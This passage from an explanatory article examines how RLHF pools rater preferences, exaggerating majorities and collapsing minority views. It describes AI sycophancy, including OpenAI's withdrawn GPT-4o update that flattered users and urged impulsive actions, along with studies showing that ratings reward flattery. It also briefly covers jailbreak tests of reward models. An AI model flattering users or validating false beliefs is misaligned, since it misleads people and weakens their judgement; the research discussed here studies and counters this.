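Developers have a reason to accept this, because it gives raters the answer they prefer more often. A randomly chosen rater would get their preferred answer 52% of the time from the proportional model (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and almost 60% of the time from the model tuned with β at 0.1. Classifiers exaggerate imbalances in their training labels for a similar reason.

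### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model practically ignores minority preferences, and traces the collapse to the starting model. Even with β at 1, a starting model that gives A only 10% of the time will give it only 14% of the time after tuning, although 60% of raters prefer A. If the starting model never gives A, the tuned model won't either, whatever score A gets. In the paper's experiments, the starting model often strongly favoured one of two answers to the same prompt, possibly because a longer answer is usually much less probable than a shorter one.

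Changing β can't solve both problems. A small β exaggerates the majority, while a large one preserves the starting model's own bias. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts. One, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other, with weight β, keeps the model close to its starting point. For two answers, the probability of each is then proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α)

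With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a model that starts by giving A 10% of the time ends up giving it 55% of the time, close to the raters' 60%.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, two small models. They call this better alignment with human preferences, but they compared the tuned model only with the reward model, so the method would also reproduce the reward model's mistakes. Their first version made OPT-1.3B's text far less natural, so they applied the new term only to answers to which the starting model already gave a fairly high probability.

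Matching the raters exactly may not be desirable. Slocum and colleagues got their best results somewhere between the usual method and full proportionality. In the data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error. If so, giving the majority extra weight removes some of the errors, as a majority vote would. But it can also discard useful alternatives. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique, a model that has collapsed onto that technique may keep trying it on a problem that needs another.

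These formulas describe a model trained to the optimum. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping earlier reduces the bias but does not remove it. They cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be more varied than the data they should match, so collapse is not inevitable. But that result concerns training on example answers, and the paper acknowledges that preference training has been shown to reduce variety. Begin and colleagues' finding that errors were more correlated after preference training is consistent with this.

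### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not why or how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A model trained on all the users' comparisons learns to leave the grants out.

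Suppose 80 of 100 users are well-off and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20 gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grants adds 120 points overall but loses the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also proved that, if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Borda count and majority rule can pick different winners. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 100 to 0, so B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%. The reward model gives B the highest score, although most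 raters prefer A. If the developers leave C out of the data, A gets the highest score.

B is a reasonable compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But its victory depends on the developers including an answer that no one ranks first. Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. The 60 who prefer A could make A win by ranking B last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals hidden context. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts.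 Scoring answers by the low end of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but it suggests that disagreement among raters can be useful information.

### Flattery as a shared bias

Many raters share a bias that produces sycophancy, in which a model flatters users by agreeing with them or validating them even when they are wrong. Because many raters share this bias, adding more raters can't cancel it.

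In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

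A small number of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reaction. The trial could not expose the problem because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether users liked the answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because several changes went out together, its account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

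There is experimental evidence that people do rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided they had. The models affirmed the person's actions in 51% of these cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had chosen posts with that verdict, so this comparison is weak evidence of how often one person would flatter another.

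Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those with the endorsing AI felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism.

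If these ratings become training data, the loop can teach the model to agree with its users more and make them surer that they were right.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. This happens if such agreement is more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among the rest. Their theory assumes unlimited ratings, so the effect does not depend on chance errors in a small sample.

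Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and β is 0.1. The preference-tuning formula then gives

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Tuned model agrees |
|---|---|
| 45% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 94% |

A small preference for correction would therefore almost eliminate flattery, while an equally small preference for agreement would more than triple it. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the 55% preference would raise this to 7%. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that there is little to amplify when a model is already confident in its own knowledge.

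To test whether public reward models favor agreement or correction, researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, flattery increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. So training on ratings encourages flattery only on some prompts, but on enough of them to matter.

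More diverse raters might help, depending on why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Some may favour an answer because they share the user's false belief, and raters with different beliefs could offset that. Others may find agreement kinder, whatever the user believes. A liberal and a conservative could then both reward the model for agreeing with whoever is asking, and balancing the panel politically would not help.

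Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because the rater then always shares the user's beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who asked, so replacing some of them with other people's ratings might reduce flattery more than collecting more of them would, though the paper does not test this.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with a 55% preference, subtracting the score gap of 0.2 would bring agreement back to 20%. They proved that this penalty changes the tuned model as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement. But it only returns flattery to its starting level, and it requires software that can recognise both false beliefs and subtle agreement with them. They did not test the penalty, although they cite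 earlier work in which a similar one reduced flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards as uneven and mostly developer-led, and calls for independent testing.

### More varied raters need more varied answers

When training exaggerates majorities, the choice of raters can greatly change the model's answers. If a company replaces a narrow pool of raters with a representative one and the share preferring A falls from 60% to 45%, the tuned model will give A 12% of the time instead of 98%. A broader pool can correct bias in how raters were selected, but training will still exaggerate the new majority.

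PRISM is one of the best-known broad data sets. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), it covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and shows that preferences depend on the person and the context. But raters can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that these answers are often too similar for a varied crowd to express its differences.

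Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three were prepared to reflect different values, such as religious tradition against secular thinking, or economic and physical security against personal autonomy, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. People in every country varied widely, but almost all of the 21 language models, answering in English, leaned towards secular values and autonomy. They estimate that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. However, the main analysis excluded choices of the Llama answer, so it may understate how many people were happy with what models usually provide.

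Researchers usually produce answers for raters by sampling several times from a model. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values".

| Values | Sets of four with at least one such answer, usual sampling | With the request for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Security ("survival" values) | 30% | 53% |

Standard training methods could not learn these preferences well from PRISM's original answers, even though those answers came from 21 models. All four methods tested did better with the deliberately varied answers. Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. They tested whether a model could learn a particular set of values, so their results don't show which values a shared model should adopt.

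### Separate rewards and other voting rules

Developers can also model groups' preferences separately instead of pooling them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences among raters can bias the reward, and describes reward models for individuals or subgroups. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF method takes an egalitarian approach that aims to protect the group the model serves worst.

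If 60% of people always want A, 40% always want B and both groups care equally, this principle leads to giving each answer half the time. That is fairer to the minority than a split of 98% to 2%. But the split would still be even if only 2% of people wanted B, and it can change when the developer draws the groups differently.

A starting model that already favours the majority can undermine separate rewards. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses different reference models for majority and minority users, so that the penalty for drifting from them doesn't pull the answers for both groups towards those the majority prefers.

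*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes adapting models to each user to avoid a collective choice. It cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, but argues that no method of pooling different preferences is neutral. The example with three answers supports this, since majority rule picks A, Borda count picks B, and more data won't decide which rule is better.

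Personalisation suits style, such as the length or formality of an answer. It is a poor remedy for flattery, because a model that learns what pleases one user may learn to agree with that user even more.

### When disagreement is error and when it is not

Whether these remedies help depends on why the raters disagree. If 40% of raters prefer B because they misread the answers, training the model to give A 98% of the time removes their mistakes. If they prefer B because they know that A is false, the same training spreads the majority's mistake. If the two groups want different things, there is no true answer for the average of their ratings to approach.

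A single rating from each person can't separate these cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts, each rated for hate speech by three people. It suggests that training on the majority's label makes a model overconfident about posts on which raters split, but acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean only that one person misread the post.

Asking raters the same question twice helps distinguish inconsistent choices from firm disagreement. If everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing A each time, a rater will repeat their first choice only 52% of the time. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their first choice.

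Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of those pairs. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded version of the same request.

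In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, so their errors did not simply cancel. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. That may be right, but someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so the measure could favour harsh raters. Removing inconsistent raters might then discard a real difference in standards along with careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering produces better reward models.

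Consistency also can't reveal a shared bias, since people may prefer flattery every time someone asks them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) proposes deciding what role raters play before combining their answers. Raters may stand in for the developer's own judgement, provide evidence about a fact, or have the authority to decide for the public. Treating dissent as noise makes sense when raters apply the developer's standard, but not when they represent people who want different things. The paper recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and handling each in its own way. A developer could, for example, pool judgements of accuracy while preserving disagreements about values. The paper leaves open how much each quality should count when they conflict. Accuracy and approval conflict, for instance, when a user wants to hear that a false belief is true.
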